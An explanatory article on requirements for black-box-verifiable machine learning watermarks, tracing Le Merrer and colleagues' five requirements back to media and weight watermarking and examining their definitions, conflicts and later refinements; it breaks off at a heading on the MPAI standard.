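# Requirements for machine learning watermarks that are verified through black-box queries

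## Checking a suspect model through its API

A black-box watermark is a secret mark that the owner of a machine learning model puts into the model's behaviour. The owner can later check another company's service for the mark by sending the service queries and reading its answers. Finding the mark is evidence that the service runs a copy of the model. *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) sets out five requirements for such a mark: it should be loyal, efficient, effective, robust and secure. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys sixteen ways of settling whether one model comes from another. All sixteen involve running the suspect model on a chosen set of inputs and comparing the results with a record.

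Usually, a company trains a model at some expense and sells access to it, and a rival then opens a service that does the same job about equally well. The rival may have trained its own model, or it may have obtained the company's model file through an employee or an intruder. The company has no right to inspect the rival's servers, so it can only open an account like any other customer.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak from January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to the sharing site Hugging Face. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model, which an employee of a business partner had made public. Later that year, a team released a model called Llama3-V without saying that it derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and withdrew it after public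 criticism. Anyone could examine these two models because they were public. An owner has much less evidence when a rival keeps its copy on its own servers and sells only the answers.

### What the owner can see

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, labels each image with a digit from 0 to 9. Each possible image corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions with different labels, and the surface where the label changes is the decision boundary. Le Merrer and colleagues call it the frontier.

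A customer's software uses an API (application programming interface) to send inputs to a service and get outputs back. A classifier outputs a label, sometimes with probabilities. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. White-box access also includes the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. *EmbTracker* (2026), a paper on watermarks for jointly trained language models, says that assuming white-box access is often unrealistic, since most people reach a model only through its API.

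For language models, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that black-box checks are much less reliable than checks of the parameters, because a model's outputs vary from one run to the next while its parameters stay the same. A public model name may also cover more than the model. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) list standing instructions to the model, filters against misuse, retrieval systems and serving software, all of which a provider can change without notice. In the spring of 2026 they sent one fixed request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names and recorded the identifier that OpenAI attached to each response to denote the configuration behind it. Over two months, the number of different identifiers per name ranged from 37 to 223. A new identifier does not show that the answers changed, but an owner who gets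 one unexpected answer has to allow for causes other than a different model.

### The mark and the key

A watermark can help owners recognise stolen copies of a model, but *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) points out that it does not prevent theft. Some watermarks are stored in the model's parameters, and a checker needs white-box access to read them. Others show only in the model's behaviour on particular inputs. Li, Wang and Barni (2021) note in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* that a checker with black-box access can use only the behavioural kind. The key to such a watermark consists of the secret inputs and the answers the owner expects from the marked model, and many papers call it a trigger set.

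A multi-bit watermark carries a message, such as a number identifying the customer who received that copy from the owner. An N-bit message can take 2<sup>N</sup> values, so a detector that can also report "no mark" has 2<sup>N</sup> + 1 possible results. A zero-bit watermark is the case N = 0, where the detector can report only that the mark is present or absent. Most black-box watermarks are zero-bit because the answers to a limited number of queries can carry only a short message. A zero-bit watermark does not identify the owner, so an owner who wants to convince someone else needs further evidence of whose mark it is.

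Fingerprinting is a related method that leaves the model unaltered and looks for existing behaviour that identifies it. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026), for example, uses full access to the owner's model and black-box queries to the suspect to test whether the suspect is closer to the owner's model than to a set of public reference models. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" more broadly, to include implanted marks.

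### Which inputs to choose

Ordinary test images with their correct labels would make the simplest key, but they would not identify the owner's model. Le Merrer and colleagues used three quite different neural networks for the MNIST set of handwritten digits, with accuracies of about 98.4, 99.2 and 99.3 per cent before marking. Two classifiers can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so the weakest and strongest of these networks can differ on at most 2.3 per cent of the test images. On a hundred ordinary digits, an independently trained model would match the owner's record almost perfectly.

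The owner could instead train the model to give wrong answers to arbitrary images. No honest competitor's model would make the same mistakes. But an arbitrary image usually lies far from any decision boundary, so changing its label means moving the boundary a long way, which changes the labels of other images too. Le Merrer and colleagues warn that even a few such examples will significantly alter the model's performance. *Domain Watermark* (2023), which deals with marks in datasets, makes a related criticism of methods that teach models to misclassify easy samples, and proposes teaching them to classify some hard samples correctly instead. These objections don't rule out wrong labels altogether. A 2018 scheme by Yossi Adi and colleagues assigns random wrong labels to images from outside the classifier's usual domain, and how much harm this does has to be measured.

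Le Merrer and colleagues looked for inputs close to a decision boundary, where models differ and a small shift of the boundary is enough to change the answer. They found them with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. For example, a classifier may label a "2" with faint noise over it as a 9, even though it still looks like a 2 to people.

### A key of five images

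The study of model watermarks covers three operations: embedding the mark, extracting it, and attacking it. In a toy example, the owner of a digit classifier prepares five images that lie close to decision boundaries. To embed the mark, the owner fine-tunes the model (briefly continues its training on a small set of examples) until it returns the right digit for all five. The owner then puts the marked model into service and keeps the five images and their labels secret.

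Extraction happens later, when the owner suspects two services. The owner sends the five images to each service and records the mismatch count, which is the number of answers that differ from the expected ones.

| Key image | Expected answer | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Altered 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Altered 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Altered 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Altered 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
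| Mismatch count | | 1 | 3 |

Suppose that service A runs a copy of the owner's model that the thief has slightly modified, and that service B runs an independent model, which does the same task but is not derived from the owner's. If the owner requires a perfect match, the test misses A even though its model is derived from the marked one, which is a false negative. If the owner tolerates one mismatch, the test catches A, but the owner becomes more likely to accuse an innocent service such as B, which would be a false positive.

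The chance of a false match depends on how independent models classify such images. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked model gives the expected answer half of the time so close to a boundary. On that assumption, an independent model matches all five answers with probability 1/32, or about 3 per cent, and has at most one mismatch with probability 6/32, or about 19 per cent. The second figure is too high to justify accusing a competitor. With twenty images and up to five mismatches allowed, it falls to about 2 per cent, although this allows a slightly larger share of mismatches. An independent model that handles altered images unusually well would match more often than the assumption implies.

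An attack here is anything that others do to the model to remove the mark. A thief can fine-tune the copy on new data or prune it by setting the parameters with the smallest absolute values to zero. People often prune models simply to fit them onto small devices. Both methods are limited because a thief who ruins the model's accuracy has gained nothing by stealing it. A thief without the key also cannot check whether the mark is gone.

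All this assumes a leaked copy, meaning a copy of the model's actual parameters, even if the thief later modifies them. A rival can also make an extracted copy by sending the owner's service many queries and training a new model on the answers (usually called distillation for language models). An extracted copy contains none of the original parameters, so a small adjustment near a decision boundary may not reappear in it. Le Merrer and colleagues designed their mark for leaked copies and listed extraction as a problem for later work.

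### Accuser, suspect and judge

An owner who only wants to know whether there is reason for concern can run the test alone, but a dispute needs a third party. Liu and colleagues call the three roles accuser, suspect and judge. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024) uses much the same roles but calls them model owner, adversary and authority.

The judge cannot simply take the accuser's key on trust. Anybody could query a competitor's service, write down its answers to some odd images and present the list as a key. Liu and colleagues therefore include a commitment in the claim, a cryptographic record that fixes a secret at a certain date without revealing it. The accuser makes the commitment when marking the model, and it covers the accuser's identity, the model and the key. When the accuser later brings a claim, the judge checks four things:

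- The accuser's own model gives the expected answers to the key.
- The suspect model gives them too.
- The commitment matches the accuser, the model and the key.
- The commitment is older than any that the suspect has made for its own model.

In both comparisons of answers, the judge requires only that the share of matches exceed a threshold. A higher threshold better protects innocent suspects but also makes it easier for a thief to get below it with a little fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues want the judge to set one threshold for everybody before any claim comes in, so the judge has to train and test its own models. The judge needs only the API to query the suspect model, and the suspect need not know about the test.

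### Marks in a model and marks in its output

The word "watermark" now more often refers to a mark in the text or images that a model produces than to a mark in the model itself. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes text watermarks, which help to decide whether a passage came from a particular model, from model watermarks, which help to decide whether one model derives from another. *PromptCOS* (2025) observes that a checker can read an output mark from the content alone, but has to query a model with chosen inputs and examine its answers to check for a model mark.

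Xu and colleagues describe a well-known text watermark that is added as the model writes. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and score every possible next token. The watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret number to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Marked text therefore contains more green tokens than expected by chance, and anyone with the secret number can count them.

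Several companies have adopted output marks in 2026, partly because Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires them. The duty also covers audio and video if a company's models produce them, according to the United Nations University. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking text from Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, reports that the mark lies in low-stakes word choices and builds on a Google DeepMind method. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI announced an invisible mark for ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, though the company's own tests found that editing can weaken it. SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking* describes a mark for text from Grok models that customers'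 administrators can switch off.

Green-list watermarks are of little use to an owner whose model parameters have leaked. Software adds the watermark as the model generates text, so a thief who runs the parameters without that software gets unmarked text. Xu and colleagues describe one exception. A developer can train a model to produce watermarked text by itself, and a leaked copy will then do the same, but the signal fades quickly if someone trains the copy further.

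### Five requirements in plain words

For a mark in a model's behaviour, and an owner who has only an API to look for it with, Le Merrer and colleagues ask for the following:

- Loyalty: embedding the mark does not harm the model's ordinary performance.
- Efficiency: the key is short, so that a check needs few queries.
- Effectiveness: the key singles out the marked model, and independent models fail the test.
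- Robustness: the mark survives changes that leave the model useful.
- Security: no unauthorised party can efficiently detect that the model carries a mark.

Other authors use some of these terms differently. Li and colleagues use "fidelity" instead of the 2017 paper's "loyalty", and "efficiency" for the computation needed to embed and extract the mark. Xu and colleagues call a mark "effective" if its owner can reliably find it again, and they include under "reliability" the requirement that unrelated models fail the test.

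## Requirements for image and audio watermarks and their first transfer to neural networks

Le Merrer and colleagues adapted their requirements from work on images, sound and video. Researchers began hiding marks in digital images in the early 1990s, mainly so that copyright holders could recognise copies. By the end of the decade the field was large enough for a long survey, *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques* by Hartung and Kutter (1999), which names four basic requirements for all media:

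- Data rate: the mark carries as much information as possible.
- Security: the mark is secret, and only authorised parties can access it.
- Robustness: the mark stays in the data whatever happens to the data, including deliberate attacks.
- Imperceptibility: people cannot see or hear the mark.

Further requirements depend on the application. Sometimes the checker can compare a suspect copy with the unmarked original, which makes detection more reliable. For example, an owner who has the original photograph can tell that someone has rotated the copy and can turn it back. A company that searches the web for copies often has no original, so it needs a mark that works without one. Some video services need to embed marks in real time. Some applications need a mark that can carry any message, while others only need a test for a known mark. Hartung and Kutter think that such a test is enough for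 most copyright protection. They also point out that the two kinds of mark are equivalent in principle, since several yes-or-no marks in a row can spell out a message.

### Strength, space and message length

Many early methods add a faint pattern to an image. The pattern looks like random noise, but the owner can regenerate it from a secret number. To detect it, the owner multiplies each pixel by the corresponding value of the pattern and adds up the products. The hidden pattern contributes to this sum at every pixel, while the picture's content mostly cancels out. The owner can store one bit by adding the pattern for a 1 or subtracting it for a 0, then read the bit from the sign of the sum.

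A simple calculation shows why the requirements conflict. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels whose brightness typically differs from the average by 50 units, and the pattern changes each pixel by 2 units up or down. The mark contributes 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 to the sum, and the picture contributes a random amount of around 50 × √10,000 = 5,000. The sign is wrong only about once in 30,000 cases. If the owner instead hides 100 bits, each in its own 100 pixels, the mark contributes 200 to each sum and the picture around 500, so about a third of the bits are wrong. Making the pattern ten times stronger would restore the original reliability, but people would notice it.

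Hartung and Kutter describe the same conflict between imperceptibility and robustness. Ideally, a mark would be just too weak for people to perceive, but this threshold is hard to calculate, so designers have to test their marks on volunteers. Even then, zooming in or raising the contrast may reveal the mark. They call an invisible mark of 10,000 bits per image that resists all attacks "an illusion" and put the realistic number of bits about a hundred times lower. In practice, they require only enough robustness that an attacker can't make the mark unreadable without ruining much of the data's commercial value.

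Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, measured payloads of 64 to 16,384 bits in neural watermarking schemes that give each part of the message its own block of the image. They argue that the tradeoff concerns the signal behind each part of the message (its strength multiplied by its area), not the number of bits as such. They found that the limits on robustness depended on the type of distortion. For instance, cropping shifts the blocks, so the detector looks in the wrong places, and training the detector further did not fix this.

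### Secrecy and public detectors

Hartung and Kutter distinguish two levels of secrecy. At the stricter level, outsiders can neither detect nor read the mark. At the other, they can detect it but need the secret key to read it. The 2017 security requirement for model watermarks corresponds to the stricter level. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, give a similar definition for hidden messages in general, under which an opponent who understands the method but lacks the key finds no evidence that a message exists. They adopt the principle from nineteenth-century cryptography that security should depend on the key alone, because opponents will eventually learn the method.

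Robustness also depends on secrecy. Hartung and Kutter warn that a mark is robust only as long as not everybody can read it, and that even a public "black-box" detector, which only reports whether it finds a mark, makes the mark vulnerable. An attacker can change a copy slightly, run the detector, and use the results to work out which changes weaken the mark. Anyone who bought a DVD player with a built-in detector could do this. Publishing the key for a marked model would have much the same effect.

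Even a robust and secret watermark may not settle who owns a work, because someone else can add a second one. Hartung and Kutter therefore recommend timestamps from a trusted third party. Dated commitments serve the same purpose in later disputes about models.

### The list for neural networks

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, made what they describe as the first attempt to watermark a deep neural network. They expected people to share and sell trained networks on online platforms, much as they do with videos and apps, and wanted owners to be able to recognise their networks there. Their requirements for images and networks are as follows:

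| Requirement | Images | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The image keeps its quality | The network performs its task as well as before |
| Robustness | The mark survives common processing, such as lossy compression, cropping and resizing | The mark survives modifications, such as fine-tuning and model compression |
| Capacity | The mark can carry a large amount of information | Same |
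| Security | Unauthorised parties cannot access, read or modify the mark | Same |
| Efficiency | Embedding and extraction are fast | Same |

For neural networks, the requirement of fidelity replaces imperceptibility: the marked network must still perform well. An owner may change the weights considerably within that limit, because nobody looks at them for their own sake the way people look at an image's pixels. Li and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that there may be no unmarked original to compare with, because the training that produces the weights also embeds the mark. The owner therefore has to measure the damage by testing the network on its task.

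Watermarks in neural networks must survive different operations from those in images and audio. Uchida and colleagues consider fine-tuning the most likely threat, often an unintentional one, because adapting an existing network takes much less data and time than training a new one. Model compression is closer to what happens to images, since pruning discards small weights much as lossy compression discards fine detail.

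### Writing a message into a layer

Uchida and colleagues put the mark into one layer of a convolutional network, a common type of network for images. Such a layer contains many filters, which are small blocks of weights that the network applies across the image. The method has four steps:

1. The owner averages all the filters in the layer into a single one and writes its weights as a list, w. If each filter is S weights wide and S high and covers D input channels, then w has M = S × S × D entries. Averaging helps because anyone can reorder the filters, and adjust the next layer to match, without changing the network's output. The average stays the same.
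2. The owner draws a secret matrix X of random numbers from a normal distribution, with one row for each of the T bits in the message and one column for each entry of w.
3. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each entry w<sub>i</sub> by the corresponding number X<sub>ji</sub> and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if Σ<sub>i</sub> X<sub>ji</sub>w<sub>i</sub> is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.
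4. To embed the message, the owner trains the network with an extra penalty for sums that have the wrong sign.

Each row of X thus plays the part of the secret pattern in an image. Training minimises

E(w) = E<sub>0</sub>(w) + λE<sub>R</sub>(w),

where E<sub>0</sub> is the usual loss for the task and λ sets the weight of the embedding loss E<sub>R</sub>. If b<sub>j</sub> is the desired bit and y<sub>j</sub> = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>) converts the sum s for that bit into a number between 0 and 1, then

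E<sub>R</sub>(w) = −Σ<sub>j</sub> [b<sub>j</sub> log y<sub>j</sub> + (1 − b<sub>j</sub>) log(1 − y<sub>j</sub>)].

Suppose w has only three entries, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and the first row of X is 1, 2, −1. The sum is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, which gives a y of 0.43 and reads as 0. If the owner wants a 1, the loss moves the weights in the direction of the row, while X stays fixed throughout. One step of size 0.1 on this loss alone changes the weights to about 0.257, 0.015 and 0.243. The sum is now about 0.04, so the bit reads as 1.

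Uchida and colleagues attribute the small drop in performance to the large number of weights. A deep network usually has many settings of its weights that work about equally well, and the extra loss term guides training towards one that also contains the message. Marking an already trained network without regard to its task reduced performance much more. In their test, the message became fully readable only when the error rate had risen from 8.04 to 10.57 per cent.

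### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a layer whose averaged filter has 576 weights. The marked network had a test error of 7.97 per cent, against 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one. The difference is seven test images, far too few to suggest that the mark improved the network.

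Their list does not require that unmarked networks fail the test, but a chance match with a 256-bit message is extremely unlikely. If the owner draws X without reference to the suspect network, each bit matches with probability 1/2, and all 256 match with probability 2<sup>−256</sup>. This holds only if the owner fixed X beforehand, because someone who has seen the weights can construct an X that extracts any desired message from them.

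Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the work with two harder attacks, overwriting and distillation. The results for a 256-bit mark in the same layer were:

| Change to the marked network | Wrong bits out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the same or a different dataset | 0 |
| Pruning 65% of the layer's weights | 0 |
| Pruning 80% of the layer's weights | 2 |
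| Overwriting with another 256-bit mark | 79 |
| Distillation into a new network | about 138 |

The pruning results concern only the marked layer, but pruning 65 per cent of its weights is a demanding test. Uchida and colleagues cite earlier work that pruned 16 to 65 per cent of the weights in the convolutional layers of one well-known network and 42 to 78 per cent in another. Pruning 80 per cent produced two wrong bits, which an error-correcting code could easily repair.

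Overwriting damages the mark more. The attacker embeds a new mark using the same method with a different matrix, and must either know which layer contains the original mark or write to many layers, which takes more effort. Distillation removes the mark altogether, because the new network starts from random weights. The distilled network had an error rate of 8.40 per cent, against 8.05 per cent for the marked network. Nagai and colleagues doubt that distillation matters much in practice, because the attacker needs data similar to the original training data.

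They also left open what happens if someone alters the network's structure while preserving its function. Yan, Pan and colleagues later defeated nine white-box schemes, including this one, by adding dummy neurons that leave every output unchanged (*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, 2023).

The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Uchida and colleagues found that a random matrix X barely changed the distribution of the weights, whereas simpler matrices that tied each bit to one or two weights distorted it visibly. *RIGA* (2019) reports a clear change in the distribution for ordinary watermarks of this general type. Its detector recognised watermarks from another scheme, DeepSigns, more than 90 per cent of the time, even though DeepSigns changed the distribution less than Uchida and colleagues' method did.

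### Capacity, fidelity and robustness in networks

Longer messages also need more weights in a neural network. When Nagai and colleagues tried to embed 2,048 bits in the layer with 576 averaged weights, 28 per cent of the bits were wrong even without an attack. A layer with 2,304 averaged weights held the same message without error, and the network's test error was only 7.75 per cent.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, put the tradeoff into a formula. They define capacity as the amount of information that still gets through after the worst attack that costs the thief at most δ in performance. If such an attack can flip a share ε of the L embedded bits, up to one half, then

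C(δ, L) ≤ L(1 − H(ε)),

where H(ε) = −ε log<sub>2</sub> ε − (1 − ε) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − ε). H is 0 when no bits flip and 1 when half of them do, at which point the message is lost. The overwriting experiments give an idea of the scale. A second 256-bit mark flipped 30.9, 8.6 and 0.4 per cent of the first mark's bits in layers with 576, 1,152 and 2,304 averaged weights. By this formula, at most about 28, 148 and 247 of the 256 bits of information survived.

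An owner can therefore protect a short identity by embedding it in a longer message, using the extra bits as redundancy. This makes the mark harder to destroy but may reduce the network's performance. Li, Zhao and colleagues look for the shortest message for which the performance lost to marking, plus the further loss a thief must accept to destroy the identity, would leave the network no longer worth protecting. If a network becomes worthless after losing five percentage points of accuracy and marking it loses one, destroying the identity must lose at least four more. Le Merrer and colleagues leave capacity off their list because a zero-bit mark has no message to lengthen.

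### Why an API is not enough

The owner needs the list w to read even one bit, but an API returns only the network's answers. The owner can learn little about the mark from those answers, because the method aims to preserve the network's performance and does not make a marked network respond to particular inputs in a way the owner could recognise.

Yan and colleagues mention that the owner might get around this by first collecting evidence through queries and then obtaining the weights with the help of law enforcement. But collecting that evidence already requires a test that works through the API. Nagai and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a stolen network running on someone else's server, and they refer readers to the remote method of Le Merrer and colleagues.

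## The five requirements for remote verification

Le Merrer and colleagues first define the five requirements for an ideal mark, then relax two of the definitions because they contradict each other.

The notation is as follows:

- An input x is a list of d numbers. For a greyscale digit of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784.
- C is the finite set of labels.
- k is the perfect classifier, which always gives the right answer.
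- k̂ is the owner's trained classifier before marking, and k̂<sub>w</sub> is the same classifier after marking.
- F is the space of possible classifiers for the task, and k<sub>r</sub> is an unmarked classifier in F that may be running on the remote service.
- K is the set of key inputs, and |K| is their number. The expected answers are the marked model's own answers, k̂<sub>w</sub>(x).

The requirements apply to a marked model and its key together:

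- Loyalty: k̂(x) = k̂<sub>w</sub>(x) for every x outside K. Marking changes no answers except, possibly, those to the key inputs.
- Efficiency: K is as short as possible, because a check takes |K| queries.
- Effectiveness: for every k<sub>r</sub> in F, if k<sub>r</sub> ≠ k̂<sub>w</sub>, then k<sub>r</sub>(x) ≠ k̂<sub>w</sub>(x) for at least one x in K. Every classifier other than the marked one gives at least one unexpected answer to the key.
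- Robustness: (k̂<sub>w</sub> + ε)(x) = k̂<sub>w</sub>(x) for every x in K. Here k̂<sub>w</sub> + ε is a copy whose parameters someone has changed slightly without doing much harm to its performance. Such a copy still gives all the expected answers.
- Security: no efficient algorithm lets an unauthorised party detect the mark in a model.

An exact copy of the marked model passes the test automatically, because the owner compares the copy's answers with the marked model's. The five requirements therefore don't include this.

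### Changes from the earlier lists

Robustness and security are in all three lists: Hartung and Kutter's for media, Uchida and colleagues' for weights, and Le Merrer and colleagues' 2017 list for remote verification. Le Merrer and colleagues define security more narrowly than Uchida and colleagues, mentioning only detection, while Uchida and colleagues also want to stop outsiders from reading or modifying the mark.

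Loyalty takes the place of imperceptibility in media watermarking and fidelity in weight watermarking. It is stricter than fidelity because the marked network must give the same answers as the original on inputs outside the key, not just perform as well. If marking corrected one of the original's mistakes on such an input, it would satisfy fidelity but violate loyalty.

Uchida and colleagues define efficiency as fast embedding and extraction. Le Merrer and colleagues instead count queries, because extraction over an API consists of queries. At the Amazon price they cite for January 2018, $0.10 per 1,000 classifications, a check with 100 key inputs costs only one cent. A better reason to keep the key short is that each additional input may require another change to the model. If the suspect model runs on a device that the owner has, queries are free, and Le Merrer and colleagues allow a key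 of any length that doesn't reduce the marked model's accuracy.

The 2017 list drops capacity, which removes the conflicts between message length and the other requirements. Key length creates a similar conflict, because a longer key gives the owner more evidence but interferes more with the model's ordinary behaviour.

Le Merrer and colleagues point out that effectiveness is an addition to the list of requirements for watermarks in weights. That list did not need it because long messages rarely match by accident, whereas an independent model may well give some of the ordinary labels that a black-box key expects.

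### Conflicts between the exact definitions

The original classifier k̂ belongs to F. Loyalty requires k̂ and k̂<sub>w</sub> to give the same answers outside K, so a verifier can use the key to tell them apart only if marking changes at least one answer inside K. If marking changes nothing, the two are the same classifier and loyalty holds trivially. The key then only records existing behaviour, which makes it a fingerprint.

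Marking a simple classifier can change its answers on inputs other than the marked one. Suppose a classifier sorts parcels by weight alone and labels a parcel "heavy" from 5 kg upwards. The owner wants to mark it by making it label a 5.2 kg parcel "light". Loyalty would require changing the answer for exactly 5.2 kg and no other weight, but a classifier with one boundary can't make such an exception. The owner has to move the boundary, say to 5.25 kg, which changes the label of all parcels between 5 and 5.25 kg. If all weights from 0 to 10 kg are equally common, that is 2.5 per cent of parcels.

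Neural networks have the same problem. A network usually computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score, and these scores change continuously with the input. If the original and marked networks each score a different label strictly highest at some point, they also return different labels in a small region around that point. Such networks therefore cannot meet the exact definition of loyalty. In their experiments, Le Merrer and colleagues measure accuracy on ordinary test images instead.

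Effectiveness is impossible to achieve for a different reason. Suppose the owner of the parcel classifier uses a key of two weights, 5.2 kg ("light") and 5.3 kg ("heavy"). The marked classifier, with its boundary at 5.25 kg, gives both answers, but so does a competitor's classifier that learned a boundary of 5.28 kg from its own data. More key weights would narrow the range of boundaries that give the same answers, but no finite number would eliminate it.

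For any finite key, some classifier agrees with the marked one on every key input but differs from it elsewhere. If F contains that classifier, the key is not effective. Digital images are finite in number, so a key could in principle include them all, but there are about 10<sup>1,888</sup> possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. The difficulty of meeting the definition therefore depends on F, which the paper leaves open. If F contained only ten classifiers besides the marked one, ten key inputs would always be enough, one to rule out each. But an owner can't list the models that competitors will train, and removing inputs from the key for efficiency can only make it rule out fewer of those models.

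Robustness makes the problem worse because it conflicts with effectiveness. Suppose a thief trains the copied parcel classifier a little further and its boundary moves from 5.25 to 5.27 kg. The copy still passes the test, as robustness requires. But it labels a 5.26 kg parcel "light" where the marked classifier labels it "heavy", so it is a different classifier, and effectiveness requires it to fail the test. If the owner added 5.26 kg to the key, the copy would fail, but the mark would no longer be robust.

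Le Merrer and colleagues note that if F contains k̂<sub>w</sub> + ε, the modified copy violates one of the two requirements. The exception is a modification that changes no answers, such as reordering the neurons, because the copy is still the same function.

The definition of effectiveness compares functions, but an ownership dispute is about where a model came from. A thief's modified copy derives from the marked model even though it is a different function. An honest competitor could in principle arrive at the same function, and the definition would not protect that competitor because it covers only classifiers that differ from k̂<sub>w</sub>.

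### The mismatch count

Le Merrer and colleagues resolve the conflict by counting mismatches instead of requiring perfect agreement or at least one difference. If m<sub>K</sub>(a, b) is the number of key inputs on which classifiers a and b give different answers, the two requirements become:

- Robustness: m<sub>K</sub>(k̂<sub>w</sub>, k̂<sub>w</sub> + ε) ≈ 0 for every small modification ε.
- Effectiveness: m<sub>K</sub>(k̂<sub>w</sub>, k<sub>r</sub>) ≈ |K| for every k<sub>r</sub> in F.

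Because a modified copy may give a few unexpected answers and an independent model may give a few expected ones, the owner declares a match if the number of unexpected answers is below a threshold. The paper derives this threshold from a statistical assumption about unmarked models.

The printed formula for the count contains a slip. It reads

m<sub>K</sub>(a, b) = Σ<sub>x∈K</sub> δ(a(x), b(x)),

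where δ is the Kronecker delta, which equals 1 if its two arguments are the same and 0 otherwise. This sum counts agreements. The text calls it a Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two lists differ. Taken literally, the formula would reverse both requirements, so that a stolen copy would have to get nearly every key input wrong. The intended meaning is clear from the paper's extraction algorithm, which adds one for each answer that differs from the expected label. The correct sum has 1 − δ(a(x), b(x)) in place of δ(a(x), b(x)).

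The relaxed requirements also need a narrower F. As printed, effectiveness applies to every classifier in F and no longer includes the condition k<sub>r</sub> ≠ k̂<sub>w</sub>. If F still contained the marked model or its modified copies, their mismatch counts would have to be close to both 0 and |K|. The two requirements are compatible only if F is limited to models that do not derive from the marked one. Le Merrer and colleagues probably intend this, since they describe k<sub>r</sub> as unmarked.

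Even then, most independent models will not produce a mismatch count close to |K|. Le Merrer and colleagues point out that a model guessing at random matches |K|/|C| of the expected answers on average. With 100 key images and ten digits, that is 10 matches and 90 mismatches, and with only two labels it is 50 of each. On their own keys, the unmarked original has exactly |K|/2 mismatches, because half of each key consists of altered images that it already classifies as expected.

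To reach |K|, a model has to avoid the expected answers consistently. An owner can encourage this by choosing labels that no ordinary model would give. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shrinks images from four classes, combines them into one picture, and assigns the label that an unmarked model ranks as least likely. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, an unmarked network gave the expected answer to 0.00 per cent of these pictures, compared with 12.62 per cent of the abstract images in Adi and colleagues' scheme. The zero may partly reflect selection, because *DeepTracer* discards any picture to which an unmarked reference model gives the expected answer. A competitor's model may behave differently from the reference model.

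In practice, the owner only needs a gap between the two groups, so that every modified copy has fewer mismatches than any independent model. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, state a condition closer to this. If x is a key input with expected answer y, f is the marked model and f′ an unmarked one, then

Pr[f(x) = y] ≫ Pr[f′(x) = y].

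A random guesser easily satisfies this condition when there are ten classes. Ngo and colleagues also relax loyalty, requiring only that the marked and unmarked models have about the same accuracy on ordinary data. Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, so a judge would still have to choose one.

### Security and dishonest owners

Security has no formula, and efficiency has only the instruction to keep |K| small. This hardly matters for efficiency, since anyone can count queries. The definition of security is harder to apply because it doesn't specify what access the unauthorised party has to the model. A thief with a leaked copy can examine every parameter, while a customer of the service sees only answers, so one may easily find a mark that the other cannot.

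One could make the definition precise the way cryptographers do. A party receives either k̂ or k̂<sub>w</sub>, each with probability 1/2, and must say which. The mark is secure if no algorithm with a realistic running time does noticeably better than chance. This would be a separate requirement for each kind of access.

Le Merrer and colleagues argue that their mark is secure but do not test this experimentally. They think an algorithm is unlikely to recognise the small changes to the decision boundaries without the key, though they admit that such an algorithm would be a challenge for the whole field. They also warn that anyone who has the key could reverse the changes. An owner who reveals the key in one dispute therefore risks losing the mark in every other stolen copy. The definition concerns only the model, so it does not cover a service that recognises the owner's queries and answers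 them differently.

A thief may also be able to remove the mark without the original key. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that use a marked model's parameters to reconstruct "approximate keys", inputs that trigger the mark but differ from the owner's key. The attacker then trains the model to forget its response to them, which removes the mark. Qiu and colleagues therefore add a requirement called specificity, that only the original key should reveal the mark. To achieve it, they train the model to give the owner's chosen label for the original key and the true label for slightly different keys. The 2017 list has no equivalent, since effectiveness limits which models respond to a given key, not which keys work on a given model.

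The five requirements also assume that the owner is honest. If a dishonest accuser presents a competitor's own answers as a key, the competitor's model has a mismatch count of 0. The effectiveness requirement does not prevent this, because it covers only the real key of a marked model, not keys composed afterwards. The remedy is a dated commitment, which the five requirements do not include.

A commitment doesn't make the key effective, though. An owner could commit early to a key full of inputs that every good model answers in the same way, and then accuse all of those models' developers of copying. The judge would have to run its own tests on independent models to detect such a key.

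### The MPAI standard

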